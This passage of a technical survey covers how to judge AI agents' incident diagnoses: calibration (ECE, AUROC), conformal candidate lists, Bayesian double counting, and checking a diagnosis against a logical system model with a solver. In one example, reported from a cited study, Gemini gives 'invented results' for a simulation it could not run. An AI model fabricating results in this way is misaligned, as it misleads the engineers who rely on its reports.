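Finally, engineers can recalibrate any of these numbers using past incidents with known causes. If the agent was right 60 percent of the time when it said 90 percent, an engineer can read its next "90" as 60. A correction that only rescales the numbers leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve how well they separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones.

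### PACE-LM

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, combined a judge with recalibration in early work on cloud incidents. One language model proposes a root cause, and GPT-4 estimates how likely it is to be correct. All it needs from the first model is the text of the proposed cause, so the method works with any model that writes diagnoses. It has four steps:

1. A search tool finds past incidents with similar descriptions, about 15 on average, along with their recorded causes.
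2. GPT-4 writes several short analyses of whether these past incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one. It then answers yes or no several times after each analysis, and the share of yes answers is the evidence score.
3. GPT-4 analyses the proposed cause in the light of the past incidents and rates it repeatedly for truth, support and useful detail. The average rating is the plausibility score.
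4. An optimiser uses incidents with known causes to find the conversion from the two scores into a confidence level that gives the lowest ECE.

The team had 98,308 past incidents to search, 2,000 for fitting the conversion and 3,000 for testing. GPT-4 proposed the right cause 43.4 percent of the time, and the other models did so 22 to 31 percent of the time.

Across five set-ups, the expected calibration error was between 0.053 and 0.084 when both the plausibility and evidence scores were used. With the plausibility score alone, it was between 0.156 and 0.219, even after fitting. The evidence score helped because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when the past incidents contained little relevant information.

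ECE can be low even when confidence scores don't distinguish correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. GPT-4's overall accuracy was about 43 percent, so a program that gave every one of its diagnoses a confidence of 43 percent would have an ECE close to zero. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared diagnoses given 80 to 100 percent confidence with the recorded causes. They judged 86 percent to be clearly or very similar, about twice the overall accuracy. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 judged correctness for the overall figure, as human labels were too expensive for the whole dataset. GPT-4 also produced the confidence scores and, in one set-up, the diagnoses.

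The method also depends on new incidents resembling past ones. In one high-confidence example, the proposed cause matches the recorded one almost word for word: physical machines with ARM64 processors sometimes failed on reboot or after a bad update. In another incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4 attributed this to outdated firmware, which is plausible, but the actual cause was a function that put processors into the wrong groups.

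### Newer models and longer tasks

Overconfidence was still common in models from late 2025, long after GPT-4. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three agents. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
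|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high and did little to distinguish solutions that worked from those that didn't. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling could cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC would still be 0.58.

Estimates from agents that had seen only the task, not a solution, tended to separate successes from failures slightly better, although the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. In one, a small change to a library catalogue's search code failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field,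 and gave it 25 percent.

Asking several models isn't a reliable remedy. When the three models predicted success or failure on the tasks, they agreed 87 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

These were programming tasks, where an agent can often run its code, and that difference from diagnosis may matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with a search tool. On competition mathematics, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.87 after training with a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to noisy search results and the definite feedback from running code. Reading telemetry is probably more like searching, because an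 agent can nearly always find a log line that seems to support its idea.

Collecting more evidence can raise a model's confidence without making it a better indicator of whether the diagnosis is right. In *CardioLens* (2026), models diagnosed heart conditions by requesting scans over several rounds. Gemma-4-31B's average confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.90 over those rounds, but its confidence averaged 0.897 for right diagnoses and 0.899 for wrong ones. Reaching 0.9 confidence would therefore be a poor reason for an agent to stop investigating.

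Software can also estimate confidence from an agent's whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they changed from step to step, and fitted a simple formula to past runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On the easier SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

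Training can produce larger gains. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores an agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome. In two text-based games and a simulated online shop, this training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent might correctly flag an outage as difficult but be unable to tell whether its current diagnosis was good.

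### Can an agent calculate a posterior?

An agent could also try to calculate its confidence using Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether language models can do this.

The first test was whether the models' probabilities were coherent. If someone gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bettor can sell them bets that lose money whatever happens. When the questions came in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent in this way for almost every model and rule tested. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. So an engineer comparing four suspected causes should ask about all of them in one chat, because separate chats could easily give both the database and the orders service 70 percent.

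The main test, ProteinWorld, is close to a diagnosis problem. The model has to identify an invented protein from measurements. It receives the starting probability of each candidate and the exact formulas for how likely each measurement is under each candidate.

Models that had to answer without written reasoning did badly. In one example with four candidates, Gemma-4-31B gave the leading candidate a probability of 64.3 percent when the correct figure was 96.7 percent. With reasoning switched on, it got all four probabilities right. It worked through the formula for each candidate, then kept rechecking its arithmetic long after it had the answer.

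A harder version used formulas that have no exact solution on paper. The usual approach is to simulate many random cases on a computer. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these probabilities:

| Candidate | Reference answer | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
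| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

With reasoning only, Gemini described the simulation it needed, which it had no means of running, and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations that gave two candidates zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero, so no later evidence can bring those candidates back. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference answer.

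This is encouraging evidence about models' arithmetic, and newer models will probably do at least as well. But ProteinWorld supplies every prior and likelihood, and nobody has those for a typical outage. If an agent has to estimate how often a locked table causes timeouts, its conclusion will depend on a guess even if its arithmetic is perfect. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on twenty questions about animals, where the model supplies its own likelihoods. There they could only measure whether its final probabilities agreed with its earlier estimates. Gemma-4-31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

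### Feeding confidence into a probabilistic model

Using the agent's confidence as an input to a Bayesian calculation can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an outage has two equally likely causes, a bad release and a locked table, and an alert is four times as likely under a bad release. After the alert, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a bad release, which is a posterior probability of 80 percent.

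A program that treats an agent's stated confidence as a prior can count the same evidence twice, because that confidence may already be a posterior. Suppose an agent reads an alert, reasons well and gives its diagnosis a probability of 80 percent. If the program then updates that figure on the same alert, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1 and the probability rises to 16/17, or about 94 percent. The increase reflects no new evidence, even though the agent was perfectly calibrated and each use of Bayes' rule was correct on its own.

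The same thing happens if two agents read the alert, each says 80 percent, and a program combines their answers as independent evidence. It also happens if the program applies failure rates that the agent has already taken into account. If bad releases are three times as common as locked tables, and the agent already used this to reach 75 percent for a bad release, multiplying the odds by three again gives 90 percent.

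One way to avoid counting the alert twice is to ask for the agent's estimate before it sees the alert, then have the program update it. Another is to treat the agent's stated confidence, say 80 percent, as the posterior and update only on evidence the agent hasn't seen. Both require a record of what the agent read, which its tool calls can provide. A third is to ask the agent how much more likely the alert is under one cause than the other, and enter that ratio into the model once. The ratio is still the agent's estimate, but an engineer can compare it with past alerts.

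Poor calibration causes a separate problem. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that when another agent uses a confidence score automatically, an error in the score can systematically bias what follows. Suppose our original agent says it is 90 percent confident that a bad release is the cause, but its record shows that it is right only 60 percent of the time when it says this. An independent test then favours a locked table by 4 to 1. Starting from 90 percent, the program ends with odds of 9 to 4, or 69 percent, for a bad release. Starting from 60 percent, it ends with odds of 1.5 to 4, or 27 percent, which makes the locked table the more likely cause.

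### Abstaining, or naming several causes

An agent can abstain when its confidence is below some threshold and pass the case to a person. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, evaluates this by measuring coverage, the share of cases the system keeps without review, and retained accuracy, the share of kept cases it diagnoses correctly. In the table of four agents, the one whose stated confidence is either 90 or 30 percent could keep its 50 confident diagnoses, for a coverage of 50 percent and a retained accuracy of 90 percent. The agent whose stated confidence is always 60 percent can only keep all of its diagnoses or none of them.

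The researchers in the medical study also tested whether the system's confidence followed the evidence. They reran the system with the patient's history withheld, and again with the confirming test results changed to normal. A similar test would suit outages. In the shop, for example, one could delete the timeouts from the orders service's log and check whether the agent's confidence in a database fault falls.

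Another option is to name several causes. Conformal prediction chooses how many to name so that the list contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, describe the standard method, which for outages would go like this:

1. Take 99 past incidents with known causes, and have the agent give a probability for every possible cause of each one.
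2. Score each incident as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true cause. A high score means that the truth surprised the agent.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general formula for its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past incidents and α is the error rate one will accept.
4. For a new incident, list every cause whose score would be at or below the threshold.

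If the threshold is 0.85, the list contains every cause with a probability of at least 15 percent. Suppose the agent gives the orders service 55 percent, the database 25 percent, the catalogue service 12 percent and the front end 8 percent. The list then contains only the orders service and the database.

If the new incident is the same sort of incident as the other 99, its true cause's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90 percent chance that it falls in the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the agent is uncalibrated or uninformative, but an uninformative agent produces long lists. Feng and colleagues used the method to locate the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. At a target of 80 percent, their best version ruled out only about 31 percent of the steps, so an engineer would still have to read most of the log.

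The technical name for "the same sort of incident" is exchangeability, which means that the incidents would be equally probable in any order. This assumption often fails in software because a new release can introduce faults that the past incidents never included. The incidents with known causes may also be the easier ones, since engineers never solved the others. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (2026) lists extensions for changing conditions, including methods that weight past cases differently or adapt as new results arrive. These extensions still need either some knowledge of how conditions have changed or a supply of newly confirmed causes.

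The true cause also has to be among the candidates. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds its lists of candidates from repeated runs. If ten runs give answer B seven times and C three times, and past cases show that two answers are needed, the list is B and C. If the right answer was A, the list can't include it because no run produced it. The method can add an "abstain" mark to the list, but that mark doesn't identify a cause.

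The usefulness of a guarantee also depends on how the root cause is defined. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free root cause analysis*, build conformal lists directly from streams of measurements, without a language model. They define the root cause as the stream that changed first. That stream is a sensible place to start looking, but a broken database may have no metric that changes before the errors in the orders service. Their basic guarantee also assumes independent streams, which is unrealistic for services that call one another, so they provide an extension for dependent streams.

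### What confidence can do for a single diagnosis

An agent's stated confidence in a diagnosis can't be checked against that incident alone. Suppose an agent that is well calibrated over thousands of incidents gives today's diagnosis 90 percent. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the agent can still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten such diagnoses should be wrong. By contrast, one successful reply between 14:02 and 14:10 would refute the claim that the database returned errors to every caller during those eight minutes.

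Calibration doesn't determine how confident to be in a particular diagnosis. Two agents in the earlier table both have an ECE of zero and the same number of correct answers. One might give a diagnosis 60 percent confidence and the other might give the same diagnosis 90 percent, and their calibration records wouldn't show which figure to use.

Conformal lists have the same limitation. A system could reach 90 percent coverage over 1,000 incidents by including the true cause in all 900 routine ones and missing it in all 100 unusual ones, so its list would not help an engineer facing an unusual outage. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, note that exact coverage for each individual case is impossible with limited data without assumptions about how the data arise. Their method aims to improve coverage where a model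 is confidently wrong, and it generally did so on image datasets.

Stated confidence can help engineers who handle many incidents decide where to look, even though no individual number proves that a diagnosis is right or wrong. If engineers have time to investigate only 50 of the 100 diagnoses in the table, choosing at random will find about 20 of the 40 errors, while choosing the 50 that the third agent marked 30 percent will find 35.

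I would put the emphasis on discrimination here.

The benefit comes entirely from the agent's ability to rank its answers, so using confidence scores from the two agents that give every diagnosis the same number would be no better than choosing at random. The AUROC scores of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviewers of finished code suggest that the benefit may often be small. Five of the third agent's confident diagnoses are wrong, so engineers should also investigate a random sample of its confident diagnoses, especially before any repair that would be hard to undo.

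It makes sense to limit checks that take an engineer's time or require a change to a live system. But once a system model exists, testing whether a diagnosis is consistent with it usually takes a single solver call, so a program can test every diagnosis, including those the agent marks as 99 percent certain. If a very confident diagnosis from an agent with a good record fails that test, it is worth checking the system model for errors.

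## Turning an agent's explanation into a claim a solver can test

A solver can only test logical statements, so someone first has to translate the agent's diagnosis and the telemetry into statements that use the same terms as the system model. This translation needs care because the solver will return an equally definite answer even if the statements misrepresent the diagnosis.

### From a paragraph to a form

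The first step is to define a vocabulary that lists the components and the states each one can be in, and specifies how to write times. Riddell and colleagues built theirs by hand for two applications, using architecture documents, deployment files and configuration files. It distinguishes types of component, such as services, data stores and machines, and types of link, such as data flow and "hosted on".

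The agent then fills in a form using only terms from this vocabulary. Riddell and colleagues asked for a component, a fault type, a propagation path and a written justification. In the shop, where the agent blamed the database, the form might contain:

- Component and state: D, down
- Time: 14:02 to 14:10
- Symptoms explained: errors in O, errors in F
- Path: D to O to F
- Evidence: the identifiers of three log lines from O

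A form can also record the alternative diagnoses an agent considered. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps a running record of evidence, competing hypotheses, conflicts and next checks. They tested it on 66 real incidents and scored the final answer separately from the process. With such a record, a program could test every diagnosis the agent considered, as well as the one it favoured.

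Next, a program looks up each cited log line and rejects the form if a line doesn't exist or comes from a different service or time. Such checks work best when the agent has little freedom. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), a detector identifies the cause, and the language model only puts it into words. The input is small and the output has a fixed format, so six mechanical rules can check the wording against the detector's data without a second model.

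### The shop in logic

A program can now write the form, the telemetry and the system model as logical statements. Let err(X) mean that service X returned errors between 14:02 and 14:10, and calls(X, D) mean that X sent requests to D during that time. Five rules are enough for this example:

1. down(D) ∧ calls(O, D) → err(O)
2. down(D) ∧ calls(C, D) → err(C)
3. crash(O) → err(O)
4. err(O) → err(F)
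5. err(O) → down(D) ∨ crash(O) ∨ other(O)

In rule 5, other(O) means that O has some fault the model doesn't describe. The rule requires errors in O to have a cause. Without it, "nothing is broken" would fit the telemetry, because rules 1 to 4 don't let the solver infer a fault from an error.

The telemetry gives err(F), err(O), ¬err(C), calls(O, D) and calls(C, D). The agent's form gives down(D). Because the form lists no other fault, it also gives ¬crash(O) and ¬other(O).

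The solver first tests the model and the telemetry without the form. They are consistent, since O could be crashing, so any contradiction that appears later must involve the hypothesis. When the program adds the form, the solver finds a contradiction. The smallest one it can return has four statements:

- down(D), from the agent
- calls(C, D), from the traces
- rule 2, from the system model
- ¬err(C), from C's metrics

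These four statements can't all be true, although any three of them can. The program should return all four to the agent, because the agent couldn't tell from "refuted" alone what to reconsider. The agent might give up its hypothesis, or look more closely at the traces and find that C's requests went to a cache and never reached D.

### Four verdicts

A hypothesis is refuted if it contradicts the model and the telemetry, and consistent if it doesn't. A separate test shows whether it implies the symptoms. The program keeps the model, the form and the record of calls, but leaves out the error readings, because including them would assume the symptoms the hypothesis is supposed to imply. It then adds the statement "O or F returned no errors". If that produces a contradiction, the hypothesis implies errors in both.

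| Hypothesis | Fits the telemetry? | Implies errors in O and F? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is down | No, by rule 2 | Yes | Refuted |
| Only F is faulty | No, by rule 5 | No | Refuted |
| O has an undescribed fault | Yes | No | Consistent |
| O is crashing | Yes | Yes | Consistent and sufficient |
| D is down, but nobody recorded C's calls | Depends on the calls | Yes | Undetermined |

The last row needs more than one solver call. If the traces for C are missing, the solver can make calls(C, D) false, which removes the contradiction, and a program that calls the solver only once would report that the hypothesis passed. A better program runs the solver once with calls(C, D) set to true and once with it set to false. Only the true case gives a contradiction, so the program reports "undetermined" and names the missing reading so that the agent can look for it. Trying every combination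 soon takes a lot of computation, since ten missing yes-or-no readings have 1,024 combinations.

### A claim the vocabulary can't express

Suppose the agent originally wrote "D is failing: O's queries to the orders table time out", meaning the lock from the earlier example, which affects only O. The vocabulary has only two states for D, up and down, so the form records D as down. The solver then correctly refutes a total outage, which the agent never claimed.

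To express the agent's claim, the modeller has to add the orders table T, a state locked(T), and a rule that a lock on T causes errors in O. With only these additions, the solver would still refute the claim, because rule 5 lists every permitted cause of errors in O and the lock isn't on the list. Once the modeller adds locked(T) to rule 5, the hypothesis is consistent and implies the errors in O and F, even though the explanation and the telemetry haven't changed.

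A simple precaution is to let the agent answer "none of these states fits", so the program can report that it couldn't test the claim. It also helps to show the agent the contradictory statements, because an agent that reads "C should have returned errors" can reply that it never meant C.

Software can check some translations directly. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible logical readings of an English sentence and compares a language model's translation with them. It certifies a translation that is equivalent to at least one reading. It can also abstain, reject the translation as malformed, or report that it found no equivalent reading. However, "D is failing" can reasonably mean a total or a partial failure, so a checker that accepts either reading could certify "D is down" when the agent meant a partial failure.

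### Hypotheses in a simulated factory

In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests its hypotheses in much this way, and tried it on factories in the video game Factorio. Each factory has one hidden fault, which the agent must fix in a limited number of turns. The agent gets synthetic maintenance logs from past faults, and it can inspect machines, wait, replace a part or refill a storage unit.

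Before the agent starts, a language model turns the logs into general patterns, such as "a machine may stop because the storage that supplies it is empty". During the investigation, each hypothesis is a record with seven fields: the suspected cause, the anomaly it explains, the pattern it relies on, the expected readings, the connections that must exist, the evidence cited and the repair.

A program decides whether to admit the record before testing anything. The named parts must exist, the agent must be able to take the expected readings, and there must be evidence for the connections. The record must also keep every condition of the pattern it cites, so that the agent can't make a hypothesis easier to pass by leaving out conditions that are hard to meet.

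In a worked example, a machine has stopped and the storage that supplies it may have run out. The pattern has two conditions: the storage is empty, and no new material is arriving.

| Stock | New material | Status of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet read | Open |
| 0 | None arriving | Confirmed |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted |
| 5 | Not yet read | Refuted |

A missing reading counts as unknown, so it neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. Testing each condition separately also avoids having to check the 1,024 combinations, because one contradicted condition refutes the hypothesis.

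The program supports a repair only if it is a recommended repair for a confirmed hypothesis and the readings still hold. If the agent carries out the repair and the fault remains, the program marks the hypothesis refuted. If the game rejects the command, the hypothesis keeps its status, because no repair took place.

Lee and colleagues ran 104 episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna. The strongest competitor overall was IfR, an agent that writes lessons from past records as plain-language rules.

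| Factory size | Faults fixed, OntoAct | Faults fixed, IfR | Failed repairs per episode, OntoAct | Failed repairs per episode, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

OntoAct had its biggest advantage on faults that required combining several logs to work out which machine depends on which. In large factories it fixed 82 percent of these, compared with 24 percent for IfR. IfR did as well or better on the kinds of fault that the logs didn't cover. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct fixed all 36 faults in the medium factories.

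These results compare whole agents, so some of the advantage may come from how OntoAct extracts knowledge from the logs. The program's record of rejecting repairs and hypotheses is more direct evidence for the checks. It explicitly refuted 241 proposed repairs, and in 233 of those cases the agent had picked the wrong part and did not carry out the repair. By the end of the episodes, the program had discarded 511 of the 522 wrong hypotheses it was tracking, but also 19 of the 82 hypotheses that named the faulty part.

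A hypothesis with the status "confirmed" can still be wrong, since two rival hypotheses can both match their expected readings. Only 87 of the 288 replacements that OntoAct carried out (30 percent) were of the faulty part. Some of the others may have lacked support, because the agent gets two proposals per turn and the second can go ahead even if the program objects. OntoAct's rate is still far better than IfR's 5 percent.

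The rule about failed repairs suits a game with a single fault. In the shop, someone could remove the lock on the orders table and still see errors because O also had a bad release, and the rule would then wrongly reject the lock as a cause. Even in the game, refilling the right storage with the wrong material leaves the fault in place, so the program would refute a hypothesis that named the right storage.

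### Programs that run but mean the wrong thing

Even with a good vocabulary, a language model can write the wrong statement. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies translations that get the same solver verdict as a correct reference translation but aren't equivalent to it, for example because they reverse a comparison.

The same thing could happen in the shop if a language model wrote rule 2 backwards, so that errors in C imply that D is down. Testing the rules on an incident where O was crashing and C was healthy would not reveal the mistake, because that incident is consistent with both versions. If an agent then blamed D for the next incident and C was again healthy, the backwards rule would not rule out the claim, whereas the correct rule would.

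Most translation errors may be silent in this way. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had language models translate logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal specifications. Two Claude models produced 1,495 wrong specifications, of which 1,230 (82 percent) ran without an error message.

### Two translations of the same reasoning

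When a solver rejects an agent's reasoning, the error may be in the reasoning or in its translation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, try to tell which by translating the reasoning twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. One translation is direct. For the other, a language model first restates each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions, then translates the restatement.

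A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs. If they differ widely, it treats the problem as a translation error. It also tries small rewrites that the original text would allow, such as renaming a variable, and attributes the failure to translation if a rewrite removes it. In the shop example, the direct version might contain "D is down" and the stricter one "the orders table is locked". That disagreement would be a reason to ask the agent to clarify its explanation before trying to refute it.

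SymDiag then tests, at each step of the reasoning, whether the facts and constraints so far can all be true together and whether the earlier ones imply the new step. For the second test, the solver adds the negation of the step to the earlier facts and constraints. If there is no contradiction, the step doesn't follow, and the solver can return a counterexample.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 hand-checked pieces of reasoning about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The task was to detect unsound reasoning, even when it reached the right answer. SymDiag scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 and beat the alternatives, including a panel of language-model judges, on every dataset. Removing the step-by-step checks lowered the score most, and removing the Self-Auditor also lowered it substantially.

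The Self-Auditor's feedback raised the share of translations that passed all checks from 53.4 to 81.4 percent over several rounds. Most of this gain came from fixing programs that had syntax errors or failed to run, and a solver would have reported those errors anyway. The evaluation also doesn't measure how often SymDiag correctly distinguishes translation errors from reasoning errors, which matters most to someone checking a diagnosis.

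Comparing two translations only helps if they contain different errors. Vaccarino and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 500 logic problems three times. About 23 percent of its answers were wrong, yet the three attempts gave different answers on only seven problems. SymDiag's two versions may well disagree more often because they come from different instructions, but the same language model writes both. If it misunderstands a sentence in one version, I expect it to make the same mistake in the other fairly often.

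### Repairing a specification with fixed checks

Asking a language model to review its own specification can do more harm than good. When Vaccarino and colleagues tried this, the resulting rewrites broke 11.8 percent of the specifications that had been correct. Their own system, DRAGO, still uses a language model to write repairs, but it uses fixed rules to determine what needs repair and whether to keep the result.

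Some of DRAGO's checks use only the specification, for example to find undeclared names. Others rerun the solver to locate a problem, or compare the specification with simple facts in the original text, such as the number of objects it mentions.

In one scheduling problem, the specification required bus drivers to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data numbered them 0 to 23. The solver reported only that there was no solution. A language model reviewing the specification attributed the failure to the item numbered 0, and its repair didn't help. DRAGO removed blocks of constraints in turn and found that the problem became solvable without the coverage requirement. When DRAGO gave the language model this result and the range of the data, the model corrected the requirement.

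DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it runs, preserves the required vocabulary and leaves fewer problems than before. It also rejects certain edits that would make the problem easier, such as dropping a goal. With these rules, DRAGO broke only 1.3 percent of the correct specifications. Across five benchmarks and four models, its accuracy was on average 12.9 percentage points higher than with a single attempt and 8.7 points higher than with self-review.

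The checks raise many false alarms. On the logic problems, they flagged 95 percent of the wrong specifications but also 43 percent of the correct ones. The rule for deciding which rewrites to keep reduces the harm, since it rejected about 95 percent of those that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

DRAGO's main weakness is that its specifications can omit a necessary statement. In one problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth. The generated specification included the fact that each type is a wild turkey but omitted the fact that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. The solver therefore couldn't reach the conclusion, and none of the checks detected the omission.

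The shop's rule 5 is the same kind of statement. If a language model wrote the rules and left out rule 5, the specification would still run normally, and "only F is faulty" would pass the consistency test even though O was returning errors.

### A small test in medicine

A language model can also write the diagnostic rules. In *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Gemou and Lamprou (2025) used one to convert medical texts into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Their system, McCoy, adds a patient's symptoms and test results to these rules, and the solver returns possible diagnoses.

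A general request for a diagnostic script gave poor results. The successful prompt specified the structure of the rules and included a request for alternative diagnoses and links between symptoms. McCoy correctly diagnosed 95 percent of chickenpox cases and every case of pneumonia and the common cold in records from a public dataset.

That test covers only three selected diseases, and Gemou and Lamprou don't report how often McCoy finds one of them in patients who have something else. McCoy must also return at least one diagnosis, so it can't report that none of its diseases fits. It can assume symptoms that nobody reported, although it keeps their number to a minimum. OntoAct would leave those symptoms unknown.

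McCoy's rules go from symptoms to diseases, for example "itching and fatigue and fever → chickenpox". Such a rule doesn't specify what other symptoms a patient with chickenpox should have, so a missing rash can't refute the diagnosis the way a healthy C refutes an outage in D.

McCoy shows how it reached each diagnosis, which makes some odd rules easy to find. In the published example, it supports a chickenpox diagnosis partly with a high fever. It derives the high fever from a mild fever, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite. Each step follows from the rules, but a doctor wouldn't accept a poor appetite as evidence of a high fever.

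### Inputs the solver can't check

The solver treats ¬err(C) as a fact, but some program decided that C was healthy. Riddell and colleagues raise an alert when a metric is more than three standard deviations from its average. Suppose C normally returns errors on 1 percent of requests, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the alert starts at 2.5 percent. If C's error rate rises to 2.4 percent, a program that relies on alerts will record C as healthy, and the solver will refute the claim of an outage in D, even though C's errors have more than doubled.

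It would be safer to treat borderline readings as unknown. OntoAct can similarly leave an isolated fluctuation unresolved when a machine's status briefly disagrees with a hypothesis. But its rules for interpreting readings are hand-written, including the one that uses changes in stock to judge whether new material is arriving.

Logs lose information in the same way. To fit them into a language model's input, Riddell and colleagues replaced many similar messages from one component with the first one. If O logged the same timeout thousands of times between 14:02 and 14:10, only the line from 14:02 might remain. A solver couldn't use that line to test a claim about how long the timeouts lasted.

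The choice of predicates can also hide a fault. Suppose D takes eight seconds to answer each query. O times out after five seconds and returns an error, while C waits up to ten and returns a correct page. If the model includes only the predicate err(X), C looks healthy, although its customers wait eight seconds for every page. Adding slow(X) would show that C is in trouble as well as O, which points back to D.

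Finally, the text that a language model translates may be wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the 6,172 questions in one part of a planning benchmark contradicted their reference answers. A faulty template had put the robot's name where its position should have been and had reversed the directions between tiles. The language models copied these mistakes into their specifications. The same problem would arise in the shop if a log collector labeled C's messages as O's. Even if an agent read the logs perfectly and a program confirmed that every cited line exists, the solver would still be testing a claim about the wrong service.

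## Where the system model comes from and what its errors do

The checks above take the system model as given. A circuit's design can serve as its model, but a web shop or a power station rarely comes with such a complete description. *Fusing Causality, Reasoning, and Learning for Fault Management and Diagnosis* (Cimatti, Pill and Diedrich, 2024) summarises a seminar where researchers discussed two ways to get a causal model. Writing one by hand requires a deep understanding of how the parts depend on one another. Learning one from data requires a lot of data, including data on situations that almost never occur, which include many serious failures.

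Engineers have other options too, and every source of a model captures some things and misses others:

| Source | What it describes well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering equations | The exact values that healthy parts should produce | Assembly errors, unintended effects, most software |
| Service maps and traces | Which service called which while someone was recording | What a service does when a call fails, shared machines |
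| Program analysis | How a service reacts to bad data, failed calls and settings | Other companies' code, hardware, connections made only at run time |
| Causal discovery from telemetry | Statistical influence between metrics | Rare faults, fast effects, unmeasured causes |
| Rules from past incidents | Faults that have already happened, and how they looked | New faults |
| Documents read by a language model | The purpose of each part, and which parts can replace one another | Later changes, and anything the writer left out |

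One model can draw on several of these sources. For example, the links in the shop's rules could come from traces, and the fault models could come from past incidents.

### Equations that test one another

A group of equations with more equations than unknowns can serve as a consistency test. If the spare equation disagrees with the others, at least one of the parts the equations describe is broken. The useful groups have exactly one spare equation and contain no smaller group that also has one. Engineers call them minimal structurally overdetermined sets, shortened here to "redundant sets".

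The multiplier circuit has five equations. The inputs a to e are known, f and g are the measured outputs of A1 and A2, and x, y and z are the unmeasured outputs of the multipliers:

- M1: a × c = x
- M2: b × d = y
- M3: c × e = z
- A1: x + y = f
- A2: y + z = g

M1, M2 and A1 give three equations with two unknowns, x and y. Substituting the first two into the third leaves f − ac − bd = 0, which contains only known values. The left side is a residual, a number that should be zero when the parts work. The circuit has three redundant sets:

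| Redundant set | Residual | Value when f = 10 and g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, A1 | f − ac − bd | −2 |
| M2, M3, A2 | g − bd − ce | 0 |
| M1, M3, A1, A2 | f − g − ac + ce | −2 |

The two sets with nonzero residuals are the two conflicts the solver found earlier. But a program can find redundant sets before anything fails, because it only needs a list of which unknowns appear in which equations.

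The sets also show which faults the sensors can't distinguish. M1 and A1 appear in the same sets, so the measured inputs and outputs can't show which of the two is faulty. A sensor on M1's output would measure x, and M1's equation could then be checked by itself. A designer can therefore find out where a machine needs another sensor before it is built.

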